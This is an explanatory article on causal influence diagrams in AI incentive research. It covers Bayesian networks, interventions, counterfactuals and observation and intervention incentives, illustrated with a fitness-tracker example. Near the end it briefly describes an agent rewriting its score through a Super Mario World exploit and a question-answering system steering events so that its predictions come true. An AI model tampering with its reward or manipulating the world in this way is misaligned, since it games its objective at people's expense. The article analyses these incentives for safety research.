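# The formal definition of causal influence diagrams in AI incentive research

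## Influence diagrams and causal models

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent events in the environment, an agent's decisions, and utilities, which the agent tries to maximise. Its arrows represent causal influence. Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford and various co-authors have developed the formalism since 2019, mostly to analyse AI systems trained to optimise an objective. They want to know what such a system has reason to observe and influence.

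Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of an algorithm that recommends posts to a user and does well when the user clicks. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make clicks more predictable by changing the user's opinions. Whether the algorithm has an incentive to choose polarising posts depends on what affects what. In this example, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks.

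Causal influence diagrams combine two older formalisms, influence diagrams and causal models, both of which are based on Bayesian networks. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis and have separate symbols for chance, choice and payoff. Causal models, in the form used here, come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and define the meaning of arrows in terms of interventions.

### Bayesian networks and d-separation

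A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of uncertain variables can take. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, already more than anyone can sensibly estimate one by one. A Bayesian network breaks the task up. It consists of a directed acyclic graph (arrows between the variables, with no way to follow them round in a circle) and a table for each variable. The table holds the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, meaning the variables whose arrows point into it. The network represents the distribution when the tables multiply together to give it back:

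$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the parents of variable $i$, and the vertical bar means "given". This product is the network's factorisation. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) explains that some factorisation always exists, because one can put the variables in any order and let each depend on all the earlier ones. A network built this way needs as many numbers as the full joint distribution, and missing arrows reduce that count. If the ten variables form a single line, each with one arrow to the next, the network needs 19 numbers instead of 1,023: one for the first variable and two for each of the other nine.

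A missing arrow amounts to a claim of independence. Two variables are independent, given some observations, if learning the value of one would not change the probabilities of the other. The d-separation criterion lets a reader find such independences from the graph alone. The reader traces the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and looks at the variables in the middle of each path. A middle variable can be in a chain, a fork or a collider, and Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives an everyday example of each.

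In a chain, $X \to W \to Y$, $X$ affects $Y$ through $W$. For example, a stock's value yesterday affects its value today, which affects its value tomorrow. In this model, yesterday's value helps to predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown, because observing the middle variable blocks the path.

A fork, $X \leftarrow W \to Y$, has a common cause in the middle. For example, many coins favour one side when spun, so a coin's bias affects every spin. Suppose half of all coins land heads with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Before any spin, the chance that the second spin comes up heads is 0.5. After a first head it is 0.82, because the coin probably favours heads. But for someone who already knows the bias, the first spin gives no information about the second, so here too observing the middle variable blocks the path.

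A collider, $X \to W \leftarrow Y$, works the opposite way, in that observing the middle variable opens a path that was blocked before. For example, a guest starts to sneeze, which a cold or a cat allergy could explain. The two are independent, each with probability 0.1, and the guest sneezes exactly when at least one is present. Given the sneeze, the probability of a cold rises to about 0.53, but if the guest then finds that the allergy is present, it falls back to 0.1. Observing a descendant of the collider (any variable reachable from it along the arrows), such as someone else's report of the sneeze, also opens the path, at least partly.

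A set of variables $Z$ blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $Z$, or a collider whose middle variable is not in $Z$ and has no descendants in $Z$. The set d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) states that d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that factorises over the graph, whereas variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one such distribution. An arrow between two variables therefore permits dependence but does not ensure it. In Shachter's example, two coin spins determine whether a contestant wins a prize. If both coins are fair and the contestant wins when they match, knowing the result of only one spin leaves the chance of winning at one half, even though an arrow runs from each spin to the prize.

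### Seeing and setting

So far, the graph has had no causal meaning. Suppose $A$ is whether a person was physically active today and $S$ is whether their step counter shows a high count, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let $P(A=1)=0.5$, and let $S$ match $A$ with probability 0.8. The graph is $A \to S$, and the joint distribution has four entries.

| | $S=1$ | $S=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A=1$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
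| $A=0$ | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Someone who sees a high count should think the wearer was probably active, since $P(A=1 \mid S=1) = 0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$. If a prankster instead produces the high count by shaking the counter, the count is no longer evidence of anything the wearer did, and the probability that they were active stays at 0.5. Pearl writes this as $P(A=1 \mid do(S=1)) = 0.5$. The do-operator marks a value that someone has set from outside rather than observed.

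To compute with it, one takes the factorisation and strikes out the factor of every variable that the intervention sets. For a set of variables $Y$ with chosen values $y$, the result is

$$P(v \mid do(Y=y)) = \prod_{V \notin Y} P(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V)$$

for every combination $v$ that agrees with $y$, and zero for the rest. This is the truncated factorisation, which appears under that name in *Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2012). In the example the full product is $P(a)\,P(s \mid a)$. Setting $S$ removes $P(s \mid a)$ and leaves $P(a)$, hence 0.5. Setting $A$ to 1 removes $P(a)$ instead, and a high count then has probability 0.8, the same as if one had merely seen that the person was active. On the graph, the operation cuts every arrow into the variable that the intervention sets and leaves its outgoing arrows alone.

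The direction of the arrow now matters. Consider the network $S \to A$, with $P(S=1)=0.5$ and $A$ matching $S$ with probability 0.8. It gives the same four joint probabilities as $A \to S$, so no amount of observational data on activity and step counts could distinguish the two networks. But removing the factor for $S$ leaves $P(a \mid s)$ in place, so this network implies that shaking the counter would make the person active with probability 0.8. Shachter gives a similar example with a fuel tank, a fuel gauge and a mission that needs a full tank. One can draw the tank as the common cause of the gauge reading and the mission's success, or draw a chain from gauge to tank to mission. Both graphs express the same independences, but the chain implies that moving the needle would fill the tank.

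A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network for which the truncated factorisation gives the correct distribution under every such intervention. Two binary variables already give nine cases, of which one has no intervention, four set a single variable and four set both. According to *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025), Pearl's definition requires the collection of interventional distributions to be specified first, and the network is then causal with respect to that collection. The same paper remarks that the definition adds nothing mathematically to that of a Bayesian network. By calling the network causal, the modeller commits to the claim that the truncated product describes what would happen if someone intervened.

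In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter raise an older objection to that commitment, that recognising an intervention already requires an understanding of cause and effect. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy, and we can give them a large sum that they know is stolen. If they do not mind where money comes from, this sets their wealth and nothing else. If they do mind, it also affects their happiness directly, so it is not an intervention on wealth in the required sense. The step counter has the same problem. Shaking it sets $S$ alone, but a cash prize for high counts would probably get the wearer out of the house. Heckerman and Shachter would define cause relative to the decisions somebody could take. The literature on causal influence diagrams mostly uses Pearl's notion, so it still needs to specify which actions set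 only the intended variable.

A hard intervention fixes a variable's value. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its parents and leaves it free to vary. Fitting a better sensor, so that $S$ matches $A$ with probability 0.95, is a soft intervention on $S$. The probability of activity stays at 0.5, but a high count now makes it 95% likely that the person was active. Hammond and colleagues also allow the new probability table to use different parents, so a soft intervention can add or remove arrows, while Everitt and colleagues keep the parents the same. A hard intervention is the special case in which the new table puts all its probability on one value.

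### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A causal Bayesian network cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose somebody was active today, but the counter showed a low count, and we want to know what it would have shown had they stayed on the sofa. The answer depends on what evidently went wrong with the counter that day, which a table of probabilities cannot record.

A structural causal model puts all the randomness into separate variables. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues take from Pearl, the model has four parts: a set of endogenous variables, which are under study; a set of exogenous variables, which represent whatever the model leaves out; a function for each endogenous variable, which determines its value from its parents and its own exogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are assumed to be mutually independent.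 The values of the exogenous variables therefore determine the values of all the endogenous ones. A hard intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, and a soft intervention replaces it with another function.

For the step counter, let $N$ be a noise variable that equals 1 with probability 0.2. The function for $S$ copies $A$ when $N=0$ and reverses it when $N=1$. This reproduces the earlier table. A counterfactual then takes three steps:

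1. Abduction: update the exogenous variables on what happened. The person was active and the count was low, so $N$ must have been 1.
2. Action: intervene on the model. Set $A$ to 0.
3. Prediction: compute the result with the updated noise. The counter reverses $A$, so the count would have been high.

The answer is a high count with probability 1. Without the abduction step, the model gives $P(S=1 \mid do(A=0)) = 0.2$, which is the correct probability for a day about which we know nothing.

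The answer also depends on the functions, which the tables do not specify. Suppose instead that the counter has two independent sources of error, one that matters only on active days and one that matters only on idle days, each with probability 0.2. The causal Bayesian network and the effect of every intervention stay the same. But an error on an active day now gives no information about idle days, so the counterfactual probability of a high count is 0.2. For this reason, Pearl arranges the three sorts of model in a hierarchy, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Models at each level can be used to answer all the questions of the levels below, but they require stronger assumptions.

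### The influence diagram

Unlike these models, influence diagrams include a decision-maker. They are also older than most of the theory above. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy) traces them to 1973, when the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which wanted to know whether to spend more on intelligence there. The founding paper, by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, circulated as a technical report from 1981 but did not appear in a journal until 2005, when *Decision Analysis* printed the original manuscript (Horvitz 2005, *From the Guest Editor*). That paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson 2005), presents the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that people without technical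 training can follow.

An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three types of node. Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, are random variables, each with a probability table as in a Bayesian network. Decision nodes, drawn as rectangles, are variables whose values the decision-maker chooses. Utility nodes, often drawn as diamonds, are numerical functions of their parents, and if there are several, the decision-maker's total utility is their sum. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, which means that the decision-maker will know the value of the variable at its tail when deciding.

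Shachter's vacation problem is about the smallest interesting case of an influence diagram. A traveller must put down a deposit on a beach or museum holiday before knowing the weather, but can look at a forecast first. The diagram has arrows from weather to forecast, from forecast to the choice of holiday, and from both weather and choice to satisfaction. Suppose that sun and rain are equally likely, that the forecast is right with probability 0.8, and that satisfaction is 1 if the holiday suits the weather and 0 otherwise.

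The choice has no probability table. The decision-maker supplies one, a decision rule $\pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)$ that gives the probability of each option for each thing they might observe. A policy $\pi$ is a set of such rules, one for each decision. With the policy in place every node has a table or a function, the diagram has become a Bayesian network, and one can work out the expected utility:

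$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{x,d} \;\prod_{X} P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}_X)\;\prod_{D}\pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D)\;\sum_{U} U(\mathrm{pa}_U)$$

Multiplying the tables of the chance nodes by the decision rules gives the probability of each outcome. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' total utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability, and an optimal policy makes this sum as large as possible. The traveller has four deterministic rules. Always choosing the beach or always choosing museums yields 0.5, following the forecast yields 0.8, and defying it yields 0.2. Deleting the information link leaves only the two constant rules and lowers the best attainable value to 0.5, while adding a link from the weather itself to the choice raises it to 1. These differences measure what the information is worth. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk,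 Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the simplest such case, in which a decision has to match a random bit and the link from the bit raises the expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

### What a decision-maker remembers

Influence diagrams with more than one decision traditionally assume no-forgetting, which means that at each decision, the decision-maker still knows every earlier decision and everything they knew when they made it. This convention requires the decisions to come in a fixed order, and it lets the modeller leave out any arrow that memory implies. In the oil-drilling example of Bielza and colleagues, a prospector decides whether to run a seismic test, sees the result, and decides whether to drill. The modeller can omit the arrow from the test decision to the drilling decision because the prospector is assumed to remember whether they ordered the test.

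Some decision-makers forget what they observed and did earlier. Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, describe a pig breeder whose animals may catch a disease. Each month a vet runs an unreliable test, and somebody decides whether to treat. The breeder keeps no records on individual pigs, so each decision rests on that month's test alone. At the third treatment decision, a breeder with perfect memory would know three test results and two past treatment decisions, which gives 32 possible situations, compared with two for the breeder without records.

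To represent such cases, Nilsson and Lauritzen use the limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID. It has the same nodes and arrows as an ordinary influence diagram, but a missing arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker does not have that information at that point, even if they had it earlier. This loses no generality, because full memory can be restored by drawing an arrow into each decision from every earlier decision and from all of that earlier decision's parents. However, finding an optimal policy for an arbitrary LIMID is computationally prohibitive, so conditions that make the problem tractable are important.

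The terms have shifted. According to a footnote in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (2011), Howard and Matheson used "influence diagram" for decision problems in general and "decision network" for those with ordered decisions and no forgetting. Van Merwijk and colleagues adopt the limited-memory convention and simply say "influence diagram". This convention suits software agents because their designers decide what they can remember.

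### Why the arrows need not be causal

The arrows in an ordinary influence diagram need not be causal, although people often draw them with causes in mind. The definition requires only that the tables give the right probabilities for each choice of the decisions. In the vacation problem, one can reverse the arrow between weather and forecast so that the weather depends on the forecast. The joint distribution is unchanged, so the best policy is still to follow the forecast and its value is still 0.8. But anyone who read the reversed arrow causally would wrongly conclude that changing the forecast would change the weather.

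Heckerman and Shachter give an example where a correct diagram needs an arrow between two variables even though there is no direct influence between them. A doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment, and the recommendation can affect the patient's recovery only through whether the patient takes the treatment. Suppose a gene omitted from the diagram affects both how patients react to advice and how well the treatment works on them. Taking the treatment is then a collider between the recommendation and the gene. Among patients who took the treatment, those advised to take it will tend to differ genetically from those advised against it, and so will their chances of recovery. The modeller therefore has to draw an arrow directly from the recommendation to recovery to get the probabilities right.

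A diagram can also lack an arrow between two variables even though one influences the other. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin toss. The chance of winning is one half whichever side they pick, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any given toss, the bet determines whether they win, since a person who called heads and lost would have won with tails.

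None of this causes problems when choosing a policy, because the decision-maker acts only through the decision nodes, and the tables are right about what follows from each choice. Hammond and colleagues therefore place influence diagrams between the bottom two levels of Pearl's hierarchy, since a decision works like an intervention while the paths among the other variables may represent only association. Problems arise with questions about changes that the decision-maker does not make, such as what would happen if someone tampered with the forecast, and with counterfactuals like the one about the lost bet. To handle counterfactuals, Heckerman and Shachter put the diagram into what they call canonical form, in which any uncertain variable that a decision affects becomes a deterministic function of its parents, and the uncertainty moves to nodes that no decision affects. Shachter does this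 for the prospector by making the cost of drilling depend on the decision whether to drill and on an unknown amount, which is what drilling would cost if it went ahead. Structural causal models use noise variables in a similar way.

Everitt and colleagues assume that every arrow reflects the causal structure of the environment, and their structural models include a function for each variable except the decisions.

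## The first definition in 2019

The name "causal influence diagram" is older than the definition that AI researchers now use. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), by Heckerman and Shachter, introduced the name for influence diagrams that meet one extra condition. In 2019 Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg reused it for diagrams in which every arrow has Pearl's causal meaning. Their definition requires more of the modeller, but it lets the modeller ask what an agent would gain from changing any variable in the diagram, including variables that the agent's decisions do not affect.

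### Heckerman and Shachter's version

Heckerman and Shachter start by defining the fixed set $F(D)$ for a set of decisions $D$, which contains every variable whose value would be the same whatever the decision-maker chose. The conditional fixed set $F(D \mid C)$ contains every variable that the choice can change only by changing something in $C$. Suppose the decisions are whether to smoke and what to eat. A person's genotype is in $F(D)$. Their length of life is not, but it is in $F(D \mid \text{lung cancer, cardiovascular status})$ if smoking and diet can shorten life only through those two conditions.

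An influence diagram is causal, in the 1994 sense, if every chance node $x$ satisfies

$$x \in F(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}(x)),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}(x)$ is the set of its parents. In other words, once a node's parents have their values, the decisions make no further difference to it. The diagram of the coin bet that leaves out the coin fails this test, because the win has no parents and yet changes with the bet. Adding an arrow from the bet to the win repairs it. Heckerman and Shachter prove that checking each node in this way is enough to guarantee something about the whole graph: if every directed path from the decisions to $x$ passes through a set of chance nodes $C$, then $x$ is in $F(D \mid C)$. A reader can therefore rely on the missing arrows.

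The arrows that are present mean less, since they need not represent direct influence. In the doctor's diagram, the modeller had to draw an arrow from the recommendation to recovery because the diagram omits the gene. The recommendation does not directly influence recovery, but the diagram still passes the test.

The test also places no constraint on the arrows between variables that the decisions cannot affect. In the vacation problem, the traveller's choice changes neither the weather nor the forecast. Both are in the fixed set, so the test allows an arrow in either direction between them. Heckerman and Shachter see this as an advantage. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), they argue that if nobody can alter a patient's genotype, there is little point in working out whether it causes the patient's recovery.

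Heckerman and Shachter's 1995 papers replace fixed sets with responsiveness, a notion based on Leonard Savage's account of decisions. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be bad. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The choice does not affect whether the egg is bad, but it can affect the number of eggs in the omelette, since a good sixth egg gives a six-egg omelette if it goes into the bowl and a five-egg one if it is thrown away. A variable is responsive to a decision if, in at least one possible state of the world, two choices would give it different values. Their canonical form requires every responsive chance node to be a descendant of a decision, as well as requiring descendants of decisions to be deterministic. So if no directed path leads from any decision to a node, no decision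 affects it.

The two authors later returned to the old name. Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010) defines a causal influence diagram by two conditions. First, a variable must be unresponsive to the decisions if no directed path leads from them to it. Second, if every directed path from the decisions to a variable goes through some set of nodes, the decisions must be unable to change the variable without changing one of those nodes. Both conditions still concern the effects of the decisions in the diagram, so a modeller who wants to make a causal claim about something else has to add a decision that could change it.

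### The graph, the model and the policy

The 2019 definition has two parts, a graph and a model. A CID graph is a tuple $(\mathbf{W}, E, \mathbf{D}, \mathbf{U})$. The nodes $\mathbf{W}$ and the arrows $E$ form a directed acyclic graph. The sets $\mathbf{D}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ are disjoint subsets of $\mathbf{W}$ that contain the decision nodes and the utility nodes, respectively. The remaining nodes are chance nodes. An early version of the paper uses "action" instead of "decision" and "causal influence graph" instead of "CID graph".

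A CID model $(\mathbf{W}, E, \mathbf{D}, \mathbf{U}, P)$ adds a parameterisation, which gives every node a set of possible values (real numbers for utility nodes) and every node except the decisions a conditional distribution $P(x \mid \mathrm{pa}_X)$. Utility nodes in this version are therefore random variables, much like chance nodes. In ordinary influence diagrams they are functions of their parents, which is the special case where each distribution puts all its probability on one number.

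As in an ordinary influence diagram, a policy $\pi$ supplies the missing distributions and completes the Bayesian network. The 2019 paper calls the policy's expected utility its value:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}} U \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

The graph is separate from the model because an AI system's designers often know roughly what affects what, but not how strongly. A result that holds for the graph applies to every model with that graph.

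The paper's running example is a system that reads a fitness tracker and recommends a daily calorie intake. This adds a decision to the step-counter example. As before, $A$ is whether the wearer was active, with $P(A=1)=0.5$, and $S$ is whether the count is high, which matches $A$ with probability 0.8. Let $D$ be the recommendation, 1 for a high intake and 0 for a low one, and let the utility $U$ be 1 if $D$ matches $A$ and 0 otherwise. The arrows are $A \to S$, $S \to D$, $A \to U$ and $D \to U$. The value of a policy is then

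$$V^{\pi} = 0.4\,\pi(1 \mid 1) + 0.1\,\pi(0 \mid 1) + 0.1\,\pi(1 \mid 0) + 0.4\,\pi(0 \mid 0),$$

where $\pi(d \mid s)$ is the probability of recommending $d$ after seeing $s$. The first two terms cover days with a high count and the last two cover days with a low one. The system does best by following the count in both cases, which gives 0.8. Without the arrow from $S$ to $D$, it has to use the same probabilities on both kinds of day. The sum then reduces to $0.5\,\pi(1) + 0.5\,\pi(0)$, which is 0.5 for every policy.

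### What the missing distribution is for

The model specifies no distribution for $D$, because that would settle in advance what the agent should do. Omitting it also lets the same model describe an agent with different information. The information link $S \to D$ allows the policy to depend on the step count but does not require it to, so deleting the link changes only the set of available policies. The nodes $A$, $S$ and $U$ keep their parents, so the parameterisation for the old graph also fits the new one, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.5 is due entirely to the information.

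This would not work for a chance node. If the arrow from $A$ to $S$ were deleted, the table for $S$ would no longer make sense, because it has one row for active days and another for idle ones. Someone would have to invent a new table, and any comparison between the two diagrams would depend on that table. The information link would have the same problem if $D$ had a table of its own.

Each decision also needs arrows from whatever the agent remembers. In the 2019 paper's diagram of a reinforcement learning problem, where an agent acts repeatedly and learns from rewards, each decision has arrows from everything the agent has observed so far.

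### Observation incentives

An agent has an observation incentive for a variable $X$ if it could do better by seeing $X$ before it decides:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{X \to D} \;>\; \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{X \not\to D}$$

The left side is the best value with an information link from $X$, and the right side is the best value without one. In the tracker example, the two sides are 0.8 and 0.5 when $X = S$, so the system has an observation incentive worth 0.3 for the step count. The definition applies only to variables that do not descend from $D$, because a link from a descendant back to $D$ would create a cycle. This agrees with Heckerman and Shachter's point that nobody can see the result of a decision before making it.

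Whether a variable is worth observing depends on what else the agent sees. Suppose the tracker also estimates whether the wearer walked a long way, and the estimate matches the step count with probability 0.9. Suppose the wearer's gym clothes are dirty on 90% of active days and clean on 90% of idle days, and the exceptions are independent of the tracker's errors.

| What the system sees | Best value |
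|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Walking estimate | 0.74 |
| Step count | 0.8 |
| Step count and walking estimate | 0.8 |
| Step count and gym clothes | 0.9 |
| Activity itself | 1 |

The walking estimate is useful on its own, but it adds nothing if a system already has the step count, because the tracker computes the estimate from that count.

The 2019 paper gives a graphical test for whether some parameterisation gives the agent an observation incentive for $X$. One does exactly when $X$ is d-connected to (not d-separated from) at least one utility node that descends from $D$, given $D$ and its other parents. The step count passes this test because the path $S \leftarrow A \to U$ is open while $A$ is unobserved. The walking estimate fails it if the system sees the step count, which blocks the only path from the estimate to the utility. To show that d-separation rules out the incentive, the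 paper notes that if $X$ is d-separated from all those utility nodes, each option has the same expected utility whatever $X$ is, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring $X$. For the converse, the paper constructs a parameterisation in which an agent always succeeds if it sees $X$ and succeeds half the time without seeing $X$.

That construction can make $X$ work like an encryption key. Suppose the tracker encodes the step count by flipping a fair coin $K$, then sending the true reading on tails and the opposite on heads. If the system sees only the message $M$, the message is useless and the best value falls to 0.5. If the system also sees the coin, it can decode the message, and the best value returns to 0.8. The coin is unrelated to the wearer and would be useless by itself, so someone who looked only for variables correlated with the wearer's activity would miss it. It matters because $M$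 is a collider on the path $K \to M \leftarrow S \leftarrow A \to U$, and observing $M$ opens the path.

The graph can also suggest an incentive that is absent from a particular model. Suppose the wearer is active on 90% of days. After a low count the wearer is still more likely to have been active than idle (0.18 against 0.08), so the best recommendation is always a high intake, and its value is 0.9 with or without the step count. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the graphical test can overestimate incentives in this way. It cites Christopher Meek's theorem that variables which are not d-separated are dependent in almost all parameterisations, and suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives. The 90% example shows that it does not, because the step count and activity are dependent, yet the best recommendation stays the same if all the numbers change a little. A whole range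 of parameterisations therefore lacks the incentive. The test shows only that an incentive is possible.

If an agent has an observation incentive for a variable it already sees, its best decision may depend on that variable. If it does not see the variable, it may try to infer it, as the tracker infers activity from steps. It may also look for a way to see the variable directly, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards, if the model leaves out some of what the agent can do. But an agent can have the incentive and be unable to act on it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot has an observation incentive for the altitude, because knowing it would help, but the pilot's behaviour may not respond to it.

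The paper applies observation incentives to a well-known question about discrimination. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of its male applicants than of its female ones, because women applied to more competitive departments. The paper compares two universities that both look at an applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other secretly wants fewer women and uses the department as a proxy. Both have the same ordinary causal graph, in which gender affects the choice of department and that choice affects admission. Their influence diagrams differ because the second university's utility depends directly on gender, so only that university has an observation incentive for gender. Identifying this incentive requires knowing the university's objective, which an outsider may not know, whereas people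 who train a machine learning system at least know the objective they gave it.

### Arrows that support interventions

None of the calculations about observation needed the arrows to be causal. The tuple is the same as for an ordinary influence diagram, and the 2019 paper notes that one can add the causal reading without changing any definition. The modeller simply also claims that each node apart from the decisions is causally influenced by its parents. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) describes the same step as an extra assumption for reasoning about incentives, namely that a variable's value can be set and that setting it affects only what lies downstream.

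Once the agent has a policy, information links are causal too, so every arrow in the completed network is causal. For example, if the system bases its recommendation on the step count, shaking the tracker changes the recommendation. The agent still chooses how its decision depends on the information it receives.

A second diagram has the same joint probabilities as the tracker diagram but has the arrow $S \to A$ instead. Comparing the two shows what the causal claim adds. The choice of recommendation affects neither $S$ nor $A$, so both diagrams are causal in Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 sense. The table shows the best value in each diagram.

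| | $A \to S$ | $S \to A$ |
|---|---|---|
| No information link | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information link from $S$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No information link, $S$ set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Information link from $S$, $S$ set to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two diagrams agree in the first two rows, so either one works for choosing a recommendation. The last two rows concern an intervention, shaking the tracker. This destroys the information in the step count if the arrow points the right way, but with the arrow reversed it would make the wearer active on 80% of days and so make their needs easier to predict. An analyst using the reversed diagram would wrongly conclude that a system with no access to the step count could still gain from tampering with it.

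The 2019 paper defines an intervention incentive accordingly. The agent has one for $X$ if some soft intervention $c^X$ on it would raise the best attainable value:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi,\,c^X} \;>\; \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}$$

The agent chooses its policy again after the intervention. In the tracker example, new firmware that makes the count match activity with probability 0.95 raises the best value from 0.8 to 0.95, so there is an intervention incentive for the step count. There is also one for activity, because if the wearer were active every day, the system could recommend a high intake every time and score 1.

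Soft interventions matter here because setting the step count to a fixed value would only do harm. Shachter and Heckerman had already distinguished the two kinds of intervention in 2010. They imagine a wizard who offers to control a variable for a price. The value of control is the most one should pay to choose how the variable depends on its parents, and the value of do is the most one should pay to have it set to the best fixed value. With the information link in place, the value of control for the step count is 0.2, since a perfect tracker would raise the value from 0.8 to 1, and the value of do is minus 0.3.

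The graphical test for intervention incentives first removes every information link that the test for observation incentives shows to be useless. A node other than the decision can then have an intervention incentive exactly when a directed path leads from it to a utility node. If the path avoids the decision, the agent would gain control over its utility, as with the wearer's activity. If the path goes through the decision, the agent may gain better information, as with the firmware. The dirty gym clothes have no such path unless the system can see them. Observing them would be useful, but there is no reason to intervene on them, because washing them does not change anyone's fitness.

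There can also be an intervention incentive without an observation incentive. If the system knows exactly which firmware the tracker runs, learning about the person who designed it adds nothing. But a more skilful designer would have produced a better tracker, so there is an intervention incentive for the designer's skill.

A calorie recommendation does not change a designer's skill, and the diagram, taken literally, implies that the system cannot affect that skill. The 2019 paper includes such variables in its analysis because the diagram may be incomplete. Its example is *Super Mario World*, where the right sequence of button presses makes the console run arbitrary code. An agent playing for a high score could in principle use this to rewrite the score, even if the diagram's creator had not considered the possibility. An intervention incentive on a variable that seems out of reach shows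 where such an omission would matter. Heckerman and Shachter's definition cannot show this unless further decisions are added to the diagram, because it gives causal meaning only to what the existing decisions affect.

When the variable does descend from the decision, the incentive is a more immediate concern. For example, a question-answering system might earn a reward when its answer turns out to be correct. People react to the answer, so it affects the world, and the state of the world determines whether the answer was correct. The system therefore has an intervention incentive for the state of the world, and it can act on that incentive through its answer. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true.

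### Utility nodes with children

Utility nodes in influence diagrams usually have no arrows leading out of them. Shachter and Heckerman (2010) require this, but the 2019 definition does not. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to omit the requirement, because an agent that learns from rewards has to observe them. If a reward is a utility node, it therefore needs an information link to later decisions.

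Suppose the fitness tracker runs for two days, and that one tracker in five always shows the opposite of the truth while the rest are always right. The system does not know which kind it has. The 2019 paper represents this uncertainty with an extra chance node $\Theta$, which affects the readings but has no link to any decision. On each day, the count still matches activity with probability 0.8. If each day's recommendation depends only on that day's count, the best expected total over two days is 1.6. Adding an arrow from the first day's utility to the second day's decision lets the system learn which kind of tracker it has. If it follows the count on the first day and scores 1, it can infer that the tracker is sound. If it scores 0, it should do the opposite of what the tracker shows on the second day. It then always succeeds on the second day, which raises the expected total to 1.8.

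The formula for $V^{\pi}$ allows utility nodes to have children, because it adds up the utility nodes wherever they are in the graph. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless banned children of utility nodes in 2021. A diagram can still represent a reward that affects later decisions, by using a chance node to carry the reward to those decisions and a utility node to copy the chance node's value.

### Whether every intervention has a meaning

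The causal reading in the 2019 definition requires the modeller to accept interventions on variables that nobody knows how to set. Heckerman and Shachter doubted that such interventions always have a clear meaning. Their example is the question of whether gender causes breast cancer. Someone might believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would alter their risk but that an operation at birth would not. For someone who believes this, the question has no answer until it specifies which change is meant.

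Their gas example is harder to deal with. A cylinder with a movable top holds a gas. If the top moves freely, placing weights on it sets the pressure, and the volume follows. Clamping the top in place sets the volume, and the pressure follows. Nobody can do both at once. An acyclic graph can have an arrow from pressure to volume or from volume to pressure, and either choice gets one of the two interventions wrong.

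Interventions can also have side effects, as the gift of stolen money did. In their 2010 paper, Shachter and Heckerman give another example, a software upgrade that fixes bugs but introduces new ones. They call the assumptions behind Pearl's interventions "quite strong".

Pearl has defended such interventions against similar criticism. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (Pearl, 2018) addresses the argument that body mass index has no well-defined effect on mortality because two ways of reaching the same index may have different effects on lifespan. Pearl agrees that the index is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which many factors would describe better, but denies that difficulties of measurement make the effect of those factors ill-defined. In *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019), Pearl adds that an intervention nobody can carry out may still be informative about those that people can. Nobody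 can set a person's cholesterol directly, but several diets lower it. If a diet changes cholesterol by $a$ units, each unit changes life expectancy by $b$, and the diet affects life expectancy in no other way, then its total effect is $ab$. If $b$ is zero, there is no point in looking for a diet that lowers cholesterol further. In some models, one can also test such claims indirectly by randomising the diet and comparing the result with what the model predicts from observational data.

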